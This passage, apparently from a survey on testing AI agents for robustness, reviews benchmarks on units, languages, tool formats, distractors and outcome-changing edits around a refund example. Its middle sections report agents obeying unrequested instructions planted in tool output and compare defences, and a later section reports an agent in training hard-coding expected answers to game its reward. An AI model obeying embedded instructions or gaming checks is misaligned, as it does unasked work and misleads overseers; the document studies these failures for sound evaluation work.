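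In 28 of 35 combinations of model and dataset, the model did best with the unit that people normally use for the fact in question, such as kilograms for food prices in countries that sell food by the kilogram. On those food prices, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 in kilograms and 29 in pounds. The next table shows the average results for the three largest models. The last two columns give the change in score from the usual unit when the question asked for other units.

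| Question | Score in the usual unit | Other units, direct answer | Other units, step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person (dollars) | 74.7 | −72% | +1% |
| Food prices (kilograms) | 54.3 | −59% | −8% |
| US food prices (pounds) | 75.6 | −29% | −9% |
| Distances in four countries (kilometres) | 72.8 | −58% | −4% |
| US distances (miles) | 92.5 | −73% | −8% |

Explaining the conversion recovered most of the loss, but the longer answers cost 185% to 302% more. The four smaller models recovered much less. Even when they explained their steps, they scored 44% lower on income per person in other currencies.

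This was plain question answering, so the size of the loss doesn't carry over to an agent that can read prices and exchange rates in its environment. The questions also gave no exchange rate, so Bui and colleagues scored each answer against the most favourable monthly rate of 2021, whereas a refund check needs one fixed rate.

### Time zones

Converting a time between zones is exact but can change the date. Suppose the shop delivered an order at 00:30 on 4 November in Berlin, which was 23:30 on 3 November in London. At noon on 4 December, the delivery was 30 days ago by Berlin dates and 31 by London dates. Lee can return the order only if Berlin dates count, so the policy has to specify the time zone. The state check should compare instants, because 15:00 in Berlin and 14:00 in London are the same moment.

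A faulty conversion tool can also make a correct agent appear to fail. In a case from *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with tool-using agents, a user asked to convert 11:00 Central Time on 30 September 2026 to Pacific Time. The tool ignored daylight saving time and returned 8:00. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, correctly answered 9:00, but the language model judging the conversation marked that answer wrong because it was instructed to check answers against the tool's results.

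### Interface language

Changing the interface language should leave the correct refund unchanged. In OpenApps, a German interface had little effect on the benchmark's two strongest agents. However, most agent tests in other languages also translate the request, and some also change currencies, names or numerals.

In LoWAgent, Monjur and colleagues built six websites, including a shop, a railway ticket office and an airline, each in English, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic. The versions share code, underlying records and correct outcomes. Three of the sites convert prices to local currency at a fixed rate, and the researchers recalculated the answers that depend on price. The table shows the success rate on the 450 text-based tasks in English, and the change in percentage points for each of the other languages.

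| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | −1.5 | −3.7 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | −6.6 | −7.3 | −9.3 | −16.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | −8.9 | −11.2 | −15.6 | −14.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2% | −10.4 | −14.4 | −15.1 | −33.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9% | −11.6 | −16.0 | −12.7 | −34.5 |

With 450 tasks per language, chance could produce differences of about four points, so Gemini's losses in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu are weak evidence of a real drop. The other losses are too large and consistent to be chance. The Amharic sites use Western numerals, so unfamiliar digits can't explain the large drops there. In one failed Bengali task, the agent found the right kind of product but skipped the price filter and chose an item outside the price limit.

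Every model ran at its lowest reasoning setting. Models that reason more might lose less, as the large models did with unfamiliar units. Training two of the open models on 15 tasks per site, in all five languages, raised their success on the remaining tasks by about 5 points, with larger gains in the other four languages than in English.

Adapting a task for another language can make it unsolvable or change its difficulty. Yano and colleagues had to change 27 of τ-bench's 164 airline and retail tasks for this reason when they adapted them for Japan. In most of the 27, the simulated customer's instructions didn't include a name, and an email address in Latin letters doesn't show which characters a Japanese name uses.

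The J-tau study compared its benchmark with a Japanese machine translation made by the method of *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages. GLM-5.2 completed 342 runs of retail tasks in each version. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the cause of each failure and attributed 54 failures to the benchmark in the machine translation, but only 4 in J-tau. The main cause was that the machine-translated tool descriptions were in Japanese while the tools still expected English values. A tester who counted these failures against the agent would greatly overstate the effect of the language.

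Junjie Chen's *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) kept τ-bench's database in English and translated the policy, the tool descriptions or the error messages into Chinese, one at a time. In 1,080 retail runs per version, one agent succeeded more often with each translation than with the English originals. The gain ranged from 5.1 percentage points for the policy to 9.6 for the tool descriptions. The agent stalled, sending a series of near-empty replies, in 0.65% of runs with Chinese tool descriptions, compared with 9.81% with the English originals.

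The English runs were done earlier, however, and the provider may have changed the model in between. When the simulated customer wrote in Chinese instead of English, stalling rose from 6.5% to 13.2% on the retail tasks but fell from 9.7% to 4.3% on the airline tasks. These results don't suggest that Chinese makes agents better or worse in general.

### The shape of tool replies

A tool can return Lee's order as JSON, which labels each value with a field name, or as a row in a table. The sequence of fields in a JSON object has no meaning, so moving "price" above "delivered" changes only the text of the reply. The sequence of items in a list can matter, though, and converting JSON to a table can lose information. An order number such as "00417" may become 417, and an empty cell may no longer show whether a delivery date is missing or was left blank on purpose.

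Checkers have to make the same distinctions. The checker in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) accepted all ten engineering task records with reordered fields and all ten with metres in place of millimetres. It correctly rejected three of the ten records with reordered design-modification steps, because the new order changed how the task would run.

A field's position can affect whether a model uses it. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) gave 15 models JSON replies and asked questions about them. Accuracy tended to be higher when the answer appeared later in the reply. Thirteen of the models were more accurate when they wrote code to extract the answer. Code that looks up "price" by name still works after the tester moves the field, unless the new format also renames it.

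The largest reported effect of format comes from document workflows, in which a model reads an uploaded file and makes a decision. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, ran 48,000 tests on four such workflows, using the same content in four file formats. In 41% of cases, the decisions were not the same across all four formats. In one example, GPT-4o correctly gave two patients equal medical priority when their records were in a text file, but favoured one of them when the same records were in a table. Decisions also varied between repeated runs, so some of the 41% may not be due to format. The workflows only made decisions about documents, so there was no changed environment to check.

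Studies of agents that look up information in files found smaller differences. In *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (2026), average accuracy was 75.4% with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown and 72.3% with JSON, and the differences were not statistically significant. Some models varied more across formats, by about 5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), which tests question answering over office documents, 7 of 11 agents did better with tables in HTML than in Markdown. If format made no difference, at least 7 would still do better with HTML about 27% of the time.

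*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested the effect of trajectory format on 100 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which agents change their environment. Presenting the agent's trajectory in a mixture of Markdown and XML instead of XML alone raised first-attempt success from 27% to 33% for one model and from 38% to 42% for another. With only 100 tasks, these gains could easily be due to chance. The change also covered the whole trajectory, including the agent's own reasoning and actions, so the results don't isolate the effect of reformatting tool replies. A tester could isolate that effect with a wrapper that reformats only the tool replies.

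## Adding irrelevant files, records, tabs and notifications

The refund task has two orders and one policy file, whereas a real shop has thousands of orders and folders full of old drafts. A tester can make the task more realistic by adding unrelated items. An agent that refunds Lee's headphones in the original task should still refund them after the items are added.

### Which additions are irrelevant

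An added item is a distractor if the correct results of the task are the same as before, except that the added item is also still in place. The tester can check whether a new order is a distractor by applying the 30-day return policy. The clock is still set to 4 December 2026, and the request is still "Refund everything Lee can still return".

| Added order | Correct refund | Distractor? |
|---|---|---|
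| Another customer's lamp, delivered 27 November 2026 | 80.00 euros | Yes |
| Lee's older headphones, delivered in March 2024 | 80.00 euros | Yes |
| Lee's desk fan, delivered 3 November 2026 | 80.00 euros | Yes |
| Lee's mouse (25.00 euros), delivered 27 November 2026 | 80.00 and 25.00 euros | No |
| The same mouse, which the shop has already refunded | 80.00 euros | Yes |

The fan is one day past the return limit, so it would become returnable if the tester also moved the clock back a day. The refunded mouse is a distractor only if the agent can find the record of the earlier refund. Otherwise the order looks returnable, and refunding it would not be a mistake.

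Relevance also depends on the request. If Lee asked how many orders were on the account, each of Lee's extra orders would change the answer.

Deciding whether an added item is irrelevant often takes more judgement for files and pop-ups than for orders. An old policy with a 14-day limit is a distractor only if the agent can tell that it is out of date, for example from a note on its first page. On a phone, a request for microphone access is part of the task if the agent has to record sound, but an advertisement for a paid trial is not.

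### Designing a distractor

The effect of adding items depends on how the agent finds information. Adding 200 orders by other customers makes little difference to an agent that searches for Lee's name. But an agent that reads the whole list, at 20 orders to a page, has to open 11 pages instead of one.

An irrelevant record is also harder to rule out when it resembles the right one. Another customer's lamp is easy to rule out. Lee's older headphones match both the customer and the product, so only the delivery date shows that they are the wrong ones.

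Adding irrelevant records can accidentally move the relevant ones. New orders at the top of the list push the headphones down, so a failure may come from the new position rather than the extra orders. Renaming can cause the same problem. Adding the same orders at the bottom helps to separate the two effects. The tester should also record whether the distractor appeared in the agent's observations, because if it didn't, the run doesn't test how the agent handles it.

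Some distractors are passive, like an old order or an extra browser tab showing another customer's account. Others interrupt the work, like a pop-up that covers the refund button until the agent closes it. A distractor can also suggest an action, like a reminder in the policy folder for staff to sign a visitors' log. Such a reminder need not be hostile and may be a routine one meant for someone else.

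### How distractors cause failures

Distractors can make an agent fail in several ways:

- It doesn't find the right item, for example because it stops reading before it reaches the headphones.
- It uses the wrong item, such as the 2024 headphones or the old policy.
- It runs out of steps while reading extra files or closing windows.
- It does extra work that nobody asked for.

Extra work is the easiest of these to miss. If an agent refunds the headphones correctly and then follows an instruction in the note to sign the visitors' log, the measured success rate will not drop unless the state check also covers unwanted changes.

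### Extra files in a workspace

Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built *DuMateBench*, a set of 200 tasks drawn from anonymised user sessions on DuMate, a commercial agent platform. The tasks involve producing work such as reports, spreadsheets and code. The workspaces already contained some clutter from the original sessions, and a program added more, including backups, older versions, duplicated text and files with conflicting values. At the low, medium and high levels, the program based its additions on about 35%, 65% and 100% of a workspace's files, up to three, six and ten files respectively.

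Five agent programs, all running Claude Opus 4.8, did the tasks at each level. Their scores out of 100 combine a checklist (30%) with a language model's rating of the finished work (70%), so a 20-point drop doesn't mean the agent failed 20% more tasks.

| Agent program | No added files | High level | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 81.81 | 61.73 | 20.08 |
| Claude Code | 81.39 | 62.86 | 18.53 |
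| OpenCode | 79.82 | 69.37 | 10.45 |
| OpenClaw | 58.21 | 48.72 | 9.49 |
| DuMate | 85.48 | 83.81 | 1.67 |

Because the model was the same throughout, the differences probably come from the programs around it, which control how it searches for files and how much of them it reads. DuMate was also the slowest, averaging 1,039 seconds per task without added files, compared with 464 for Claude Code. It may have spent some of that time checking which files were relevant, but the experiment didn't test this.

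DuMate's result needs independent confirmation because the tasks came from its users and some of the researchers have published a paper presenting a DuMate system.

Some of the added files may not have been distractors. An older sales table with a similar name and different figures is irrelevant only if something in the workspace shows which table is current. DuMate's small loss suggests that most tasks were still solvable, but when two files conflicted and neither was clearly current, an agent could have lost points for a reasonable choice.

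Niu and colleagues also examined 50 incomplete runs by each of DuMate and Claude Code, from the tests without added files. They attributed 36% of Claude Code's failures to losing track of the requirements or the relevant context, compared with 14% of DuMate's. This fits Claude Code's larger loss when the clutter increased. Unfinished work, including runs that reached the time limit, accounted for 32% of Claude Code's failures and 28% of DuMate's. The test environment also had missing software and network faults, so clutter was not the only difficulty in these runs.

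### More distractors, and more similar ones

*MINTEVAL* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared similar and dissimilar distractors in a memory test, where a system reads a series of facts and then answers questions. The facts were short sentences about people moving between rooms and picking things up. The researchers inserted one, three or five extra sentences between facts, either in the same style or taken from novels. They tested a model that received the whole text, a system that searched it for relevant passages, and one that condensed it into a stored memory.

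Accuracy generally fell as the number of distractors grew. The type of distractor made little difference overall for two of the three systems, but the search-based system did worse with sentences from novels than with sentences in the same style, because it retrieved the novel sentences more often. An agent's search tool can therefore retrieve distractors that a person would dismiss at once.

Adding sentences in the same style hurt performance more on questions that involved counting or recalling an earlier state than on questions about the latest state. Part of that loss may come from a flaw in the test. Lee and colleagues removed sentences "sharing the same subject and object" to keep the answers unchanged. If only sentences that matched on both were removed, "Mary picked up the milk" could stay in a story where only Daniel had handled the milk, and it would change the answer to the benchmark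 question "How many total times has milk been picked up?"

In *SKILL.state*, Badhe, Tiwari and Chung (2026) varied the number of distractors in a simulated warehouse. Agents using Gemini 3 Flash worked through 50 steps, each with 5, 20 or 50 distracting events, such as routine system messages. The table shows the percentage of correct actions.

| What the agent received at each step | 5 events | 20 events | 50 events |
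|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 68% | 61% | 53% |
| Summary and recent steps | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Full history and a record of the current state | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Record of the current state, without the history | 100% | 97% | 98% |

The last row is the researchers' own design, which they say is robust because distractors never reach later prompts. But the agent that received both the full history and a record of the current state did just as well, although the distractors stayed in its prompt. The record therefore seems to matter more than removing the distractors.

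The effect of the first five distractors per step is uncertain. In a separate warehouse experiment of the same length without added distractors, the agent with only the full history got 88% of actions right. But the other three agents got 93% to 96%, which is lower than their scores with five distractors per step, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

### Pop-ups and notifications

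*AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested interruptions on phones by modifying AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in Android apps. It gave each task one of 24 kinds of change and kept the original state checks. In 44 tasks the change was an interruption, such as an advertisement, consent form, security warning, update prompt or notification.

The eight agents used open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest agents. Among the GUI-Owl models, interruptions lowered the success rate by 30 points for the model with 2 billion parameters, 2 points for the one with 4 billion and 26 points for the one with 32 billion. The 4-billion-parameter model solved only 32% of these tasks without interruptions, so its success rate could not fall as far. Each agent attempted each version of a task once, and one task out of 44 changes the success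 rate by 2.3 points, so small differences mean little.

Message notifications did the most harm. Across six models and the five tasks with this interruption, 22 of 30 attempts succeeded without the notification and 4 of 30 with it. This is an extreme case, because Liu and colleagues singled out the three kinds of change, out of 24, that lowered every model's success. Consent forms and update prompts harmed one of the same models much less.

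Liu and colleagues went through the failed runs by hand. In one, a security warning appeared while the agent was supposed to be making a recording in an audio app. The agent opened the phone's security settings, got stuck there and never made the recording, although it had completed the same task when no warning appeared. Other agents closed an interruption and then declared the whole task finished. Some dismissed the interruption correctly but resumed the task at the wrong point or started over.

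Some agents ran out of steps because they kept exploring the interruption. The limit was 20 times the number of steps a person needed, so closing one window could not have used it up.

The researchers then added a check before every action. The model examined the screen and its recent actions for problems, such as an unrelated window in the way or a screen that no longer belonged to the task, and tried to fix any it found before continuing. The check reduced GUI-Owl-7B's failed tasks from 60 to 50 with the changes and from 44 to 35 without them. It made the agent better in general but hardly reduced the harm done by the changes, which caused 16 extra failures before the check was added and 15 afterwards. These figures cover all 24 kinds of change, so they don't show how well the check handles interruptions.

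### Items that suggest an action

An agent can't safely ignore every instruction it finds in its environment, because the user may expect it to follow some of them, such as build instructions in a project's documentation. *No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could tell useful instructions from irrelevant ones. It adapted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which agents work by typing commands.

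For each task, the researchers moved necessary details from the user's request to a place where the agent was likely to look. Beside these details, which they called the cue, they placed a distractor, a harmless request unrelated to the user's goal. In one task, the agent had to recover missing database records. The cue explained how the file was damaged, and the distractor was a request to save the operating system's kernel version in a file.

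The original state checks could not detect this extra work because the researchers had chosen distractors that didn't interfere with the main task. An agent that obeyed them could still pass, so the researchers wrote a separate check for traces of the unrequested work.

Ten models ran in the same agent program, three times per task. The table shows five of them. The third column counts only tasks that the agent could solve with the original, complete request.

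| Model | Solved the original tasks | Solved the task after seeing the cue | Ignored the distractor after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51% | 66% | 50% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31% | 72% | 52% |

GPT-5.5 was the most capable of the ten models, but it did the unrequested work in 73% of the runs where it saw the distractor. In most of their mistakes, the agents finished the user's task but also followed the cue and did the extra work.

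In the database task, Claude Opus 4.7 said it was ignoring the request about the kernel because the request had not come from the user. The cue hadn't come from the user either, so this reason can't fully explain how the model chose between them.

Mavali and colleagues multiply the last two columns into a single score, which is 72% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 23% for GPT-5.5. This score is not the share of runs in which the agent did everything right. An agent that followed both instructions in half of its runs and neither in the other half would score 50% × 50% = 25%, although half of its runs were fully correct. Reporting the two percentages separately is more informative.

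GPT-5.5 solved 73% of the original tasks and 62% of the adapted ones, but this drop doesn't isolate the effect of the distractor either, because the adapted tasks also had less complete requests. An agent that never found the cue would usually fail even without a distractor.

Two further experiments, with MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen-3.6-35B, varied how closely the distractor related to the task. In runs where MiniMax M2.7 saw the distractor, the model followed it 12% of the time when it had no connection to the task, 32% when it fitted the general setting, and 50% when it closely matched the task. Qwen-3.6-35B showed the same trend.

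The agents also followed the distractor more often when the cue was beside it, by 9 to 19 percentage points. Mavali and colleagues conclude that useful information makes whatever appears next to it more credible. But removing the cue also removed details the agent needed for its task, which may have changed its behaviour in other ways. A cleaner test would put those details in the user's request and leave only the distractor in the environment.

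The distractor's location mattered less, except when it was in a media file. Agents followed 66.2% of distractors in command output, 52.5% in code comments and 72.8% in data files, but only 10.8% in images, video and similar files. The researchers suspect that models couldn't reliably read text in those formats. Each task had its distractor in only one place, so differences between the tasks may also have contributed.

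Deciding what counts as irrelevant took a lot of work. Four reviewers examined every task, and 60 of the 89 needed at least one revision. The reviewers disagreed mostly about whether the cue restored the missing details, not about the distractor. The researchers also excluded six tasks from the analysis because Claude Opus 4.7 could solve them without the cue.

Finally, the team tried six existing methods for stopping agents from obeying instructions in tool output. All six reduced unrequested work, but most also lowered the share of tasks solved. One of them, SIC, uses a language model to clean tool output before the agent reads it. With GPT-5.4 mini, SIC cut unrequested work from 65% to 3% of runs, but the share of tasks solved fell from 36% to 1% because the filter also removed the cues. With the same model, Task Shield cut unrequested work to 7% of runs and the agent still solved 33%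 of tasks, but the method worked less well with MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen-3.6-35B. Task Shield relies on the agent's own model to judge what is relevant, so how selective it is depends on that model.

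## Changes that should alter the outcome

An agent that ignores the environment, such as the careless agent that refunds the first order, can pass many invariance tests. An agent that has memorized the answer to Lee's task (80.00 euros against order A-1042) from its training or an earlier run can pass them too. To catch the agent that memorized the answer, the tester needs a follow-up task in which that answer is wrong.

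### Three agents and four tests

The table scores three invented agents by comparing each agent's final state with the correct refund for that version of the task. The reader agent looks up the orders, the policy and the clock, and applies the policy correctly. The replayer always refunds 80.00 euros against A-1042. The decliner always replies that it can't help, and changes nothing.

| Test | Correct refund | Reader | Replayer | Decliner |
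|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source task | 80.00 euros | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Policy file renamed | 80.00 euros | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Clock set back to 14 November | 125.00 euros | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Clock set forward to 15 December | None | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Lee can return both the headphones, delivered 4 days earlier, and the keyboard, delivered 25 days earlier, on 14 November, but can return neither on 15 December.

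Of these three agents, only the reader passes the 14 November test, but an agent that ignores the time limit and refunds everything would also pass. That agent would fail the 15 December test, but the decliner would pass it. A tester therefore needs versions with different correct results, and should credit an agent with reading the environment only if it passes all of them.

The success drop alone can mislead here. The decliner's success rate goes from 0% on the source task to 100% on 15 December, a drop of −100 points, which looks like a large improvement. Comparing final states can also mislead, because the decliner makes the same mistake before and after the renaming.

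### Contrast sets and directional tests

Researchers who test language models on text have long paired changes that should matter with changes that should not. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing specific abilities of a model. The textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes its three types of test. A minimum functionality test checks one behaviour with simple examples. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should leave the prediction the same. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the prediction in a known direction. For example, adding a complaint to a restaurant review should not make the model rate it more positive.

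*Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) links CheckList to metamorphic testing. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) sets a stricter standard. It defines a contrast set as any sample of the inputs x′ within a small distance of an input x, d(x, x′) < ε, with their correct labels. A model has contrast consistency if it labels every member of the set correctly. If we count a change to one value as a small distance, the four versions of the refund task form a contrast set, and only the reader is consistent on it.

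An agent is less likely to get every version right when the set is larger. If it succeeds in 80% of runs on each of four versions, and the results are independent, it gets all four right only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A low consistency score may therefore reflect ordinary variation between runs, so the tester should also report the success rate on each version.

*Vis2State* (2026) shows why one experiment should include both kinds of change. It studies programs that solve visual puzzles from a structured description of the picture. The researchers took 200 correctly answered questions from each of two datasets, then edited the descriptions without changing the programs.

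| Edit to the description | AlgoPuzzleVQA | PuzzleVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Should change the answer | 98.0% correct | 93.5% correct |
| Should not change the answer | 100.0% correct | 98.5% correct |

On PuzzleVQA, the programs got 13 questions wrong after the answer-changing edits and 3 after the other edits. Without the second count, a tester couldn't tell how many of the 13 errors came from editing the description rather than from changing the answer.

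### Ways to change the correct result

The next table lists changes to the refund task with the clock left at 4 December.

| Change | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The keyboard's delivery date moves to 4 November | Refunds of 80.00 and 45.00 euros |
| The keyboard's delivery date moves to 3 November | Refund of 80.00 euros |
| The two orders swap delivery dates | Refund of 45.00 euros against A-1043 |
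| The headphones order disappears | No refund |
| The headphones' delivery date disappears | No refund until someone supplies the date |

In the first two rows, a fact moves across a decision threshold, the 30-day limit. An agent could fail this pair just because it miscounts days, so the tester should also include a date well inside the limit, such as 20 November. An agent that handles 20 November correctly but not 4 November is probably reading the date and making a mistake at the limit.

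Swapping values leaves the database with the same dates and prices as before, so the agent can't succeed by noticing a new value. As with renaming, the tester also has to make the swap in the emails and invoices.

The deciding value may also lie outside the record the request concerns. For example, extending the return period from 30 to 60 days makes the keyboard returnable without any change to its order. Pan and Chen (2026), in *The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision*, test this in scientific records. They describe two laboratory notebooks that both report p = 0.03, which would usually count as statistically significant. One researcher fixed the outcome and sample size in advance. The other inspected twenty outcomes and stopped when one crossed the threshold, so that result supports only an exploratory claim. Each pair of histories in their 64 tasks differs in one decisive value, and a program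 determines whether the correct decision should change.

Removing the target makes "this cannot be done" the correct answer. But an agent that crashes immediately also leaves the database unchanged, so a state check alone would pass it. The tester should require a closing message that gives the reason, or check that the agent looked up the orders before it stopped.

Withholding evidence is different because, without the delivery date, the records don't show whether Lee qualifies for a refund. The tester has to remove every copy of the date, including the one in the confirmation email, and the policy should state that staff may not refund an order without a delivery date. Otherwise a refund might be reasonable.

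A tester can also use an ordered change, which predicts only the direction of the effect. In Gupta's travel task, where the agent must book the cheaper of two flights at 500 and 300, adding another flight that meets the request should never raise the price paid, because the minimum of a set can't rise when the set gains a member:

min(F ∪ {x}) ≤ min(F),

where F is the set of fares and x is the new one. A new flight at 250 lowers the correct price to 250, and one at 400 leaves it at 300.

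If the agent pays 300 before the addition and 500 after it, at least one of the runs was wrong. The addition may not be the cause, since results also vary between runs. The relation is also weak, because an agent that always books the 500 flight never violates it. A similar relation applies to the refund task, where an agent's total should never rise as the clock moves forward. The correct total is 125 euros on 14 November, 80 on 4 December and 0 on 15 December.

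### Agents that act without the evidence

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, withheld evidence from agents that act through tools. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases from areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. In some cases the agent must establish certain facts and then take exactly one action. For instance, it must confirm that a charge is a duplicate before refunding it.

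For 43 of these single-action cases, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable and left the request and the tools unchanged. For 22 of them, they also made a version in which an edited field showed that the action was not allowed. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, each in its associated agent program.

Withholding the record lowered the agents' rate of acting by 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points, but they still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs. The contradictory field lowered the rate by 54.5 to 70.0 points. Contradiction may not generally be the stronger signal, because DeepSeek and GLM acted about equally often with either change when they ran in a different agent program.

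The agents had usually tried to get the missing information. In 65 of the 66 runs in which an agent acted without the record, it had called the affected tool at some point. Lin and colleagues can't tell whether the agent noticed that the record was missing before it acted.

They then varied how the agent learned about the gap, while keeping the record unavailable. The table shows how many of the 43 cases each agent acted in.

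| Condition | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record withheld | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Relevant tool replies supplied at the start | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Requester claims to have checked the record | 6 | 10 | 6 |

Supplying the replies clearly helped only Qwen, since the 95% intervals for the other two include or reach zero. The requester's assurance that the record was satisfactory made all three agents act much less. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a reaction to a claim that conflicts with the evidence, but the assurance also mentions the missing record, which alone may have drawn attention to it. A general warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had little effect, with 21, 20 and 21 actions.

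In the distractor arm, the researchers added irrelevant records to the tool replies they had supplied, both with complete evidence and with the decisive record withheld. The table shows the change the distractors caused.

| Effect of adding distractors | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups per run, complete evidence | +1.65 | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| Lookups per run, record withheld | +1.02 | +1.19 | +1.02 |
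| Share of runs with an action, complete evidence | −2.3 points | −2.4 points | 0.0 points |
| Share of runs with an action, record withheld | +4.7 points | +4.8 points | +9.3 points |

With the record withheld, the distractors made every agent look up more information, and all three intervals exclude zero. The extra lookups did not make the agents more cautious. They acted slightly more often, but only by two to four cases per agent, which could be due to chance.

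SafeActBench also detects agents that decline to act without investigating fully. In 175 cases the correct result is no action, but an agent succeeds only if it completes the required investigation before it stops. Across ten combinations of model and agent program, success on these cases ranged from 34.3% to 72.6%. In 21.7% to 62.9% of runs, the agent took no action but stopped investigating too early.

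### Decisions that turn on hidden context

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, put the decisive evidence on pages the agent has to look for. Their benchmark, MIRAGE, has 750 tasks in a shop's back office, a discussion forum and Wikipedia. The first page often points to the wrong decision. For example, a refund request may look fraudulent until the agent opens the customer's order history.

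Eight models attempted a sample of 115 tasks and received three separate scores. Investigation is the share of required pages that the agent visited. Reasoning is a language model's rating of the agent's explanation against the known facts. Decision is whether the final verdict was right, with partial credit for a near-equivalent one.

The decision score was higher than the reasoning score in 22 of 24 combinations of model and site. On the forum, Qwen-3 235B scored 76.7% for its decisions and 30.3% for its reasoning. Because there are only a few possible verdicts, an agent can often reach the right one without the evidence, as the decliner does on 15 December. In 12.6% of 2,424 runs, the agent's explanation included invented facts.

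Sakib and colleagues also ran the tasks with hints about where to look. The table shows the average gains in percentage points.

| Site | Investigation | Reasoning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | +16.0 | +7.7 | +11.4 |
| Forum | +9.0 | +6.2 | +7.9 |
| Wikipedia | +3.2 | +4.6 | 0.0 |

The shop and forum results suggest that poor searching caused many of the wrong decisions. For Wikipedia, the researchers conclude that reasoning is the bottleneck because the hints improved investigation but not decisions, but the support for this is weak. Investigation scores were about 30% without hints, largely because every agent got credit for the page it started on, and the hints added only 3.2 points, so most agents had probably still not seen the decisive evidence.

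MIRAGE does not pair each task with a version in which the hidden evidence differs. A tester could add such a version of the refund task. Suppose the order page shows that the keyboard's return period has ended, but an internal note extends it to January. Deleting the note changes the correct refund but not the order page. An agent that relies only on the order page must get one version wrong.

### Facts that have gone out of date

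Agents that work with the same person for months store facts about them, and new information can make a stored fact wrong without mentioning it. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user cycles to work and months later mentions breaking a leg. An assistant that then suggests a cycle route has remembered how the user used to commute but failed to update that fact.

The STALE benchmark has 400 such conflicts, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In half of them, the new statement concerns the same fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities in Portland. In the other half, it concerns a different fact that affects the old one, as with the broken leg. Chao and colleagues asked each system three questions about every conflict. The table gives the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the existing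 systems they tested.

| Question | Same fact | Linked fact |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92.0% | 69.0% |
| Assumes that the old fact still holds | 30.0% | 14.0% |
| Depends on the new situation but mentions neither fact | 71.0% | 55.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2% overall. It usually recognised an outdated fact when asked directly, but often accepted it when it was a premise of the question. Similarly, an agent might refund Lee's keyboard because it accepts the claim in the request "Refund the keyboard, it's still within 30 days".

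Every scenario in STALE contains a conflict, so a system that always answered that the old fact no longer holds would do well on the first question. Matching histories without the later statement would expose this. STALE also evaluates text rather than changes to records. A language model judged the text, and its verdicts agreed with human ones in 95.8% of cases.

### Checking an answer on altered copies

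In *EnvLunch*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) saw agents turn into replayers during training. They gave an agent a database and the result of a hidden query, and rewarded it for writing a query that produced the same result. When they checked its queries only on the original database, the agent stopped looking at the data and wrote queries with the expected values hard-coded.

Suppose the target result is 80.00, the total Lee can get back. A correct query adds up the prices of orders delivered in the past 30 days, while a hard-coded query returns the constant 80.00. On a copy of the database without the headphones order, the correct query returns 0 and the hard-coded one still returns 80.00.

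EnvLunch uses this difference. It makes two or three altered copies of the data, which the agent never sees. In each copy it deletes 30% of the rows from every table with at least 20 rows, along with any rows elsewhere that refer to them. For data that agents analyse in Python, it also rescales numerical columns. It then runs both the agent's query and the hidden one on every copy. The reward is

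R = (1 + 0.5(1 − t/t_max)) × min(m₁, …, m_K),

where m_k, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the two results agree on copy k, t is the number of turns the agent took and t_max is the limit on turns. Because the formula takes the lowest agreement, a query that matches on one copy and fails completely on another earns nothing. Full agreement on every copy is necessary for the full reward. The researchers kept a hidden query only if its result changed on at least one copy, since otherwise a constant could still match everywhere.

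The table gives accuracy on 208 new tasks of the same kind.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 28.1 |
| Trained without altered copies | 16.8 |
| Trained with altered copies | 46.1 |

The agent did worse after training against a single version than with no training. Like a state check that reads the correct values from the initial state, the hidden query gives the new correct result when run on any altered copy.

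### Poor search or a remembered answer?

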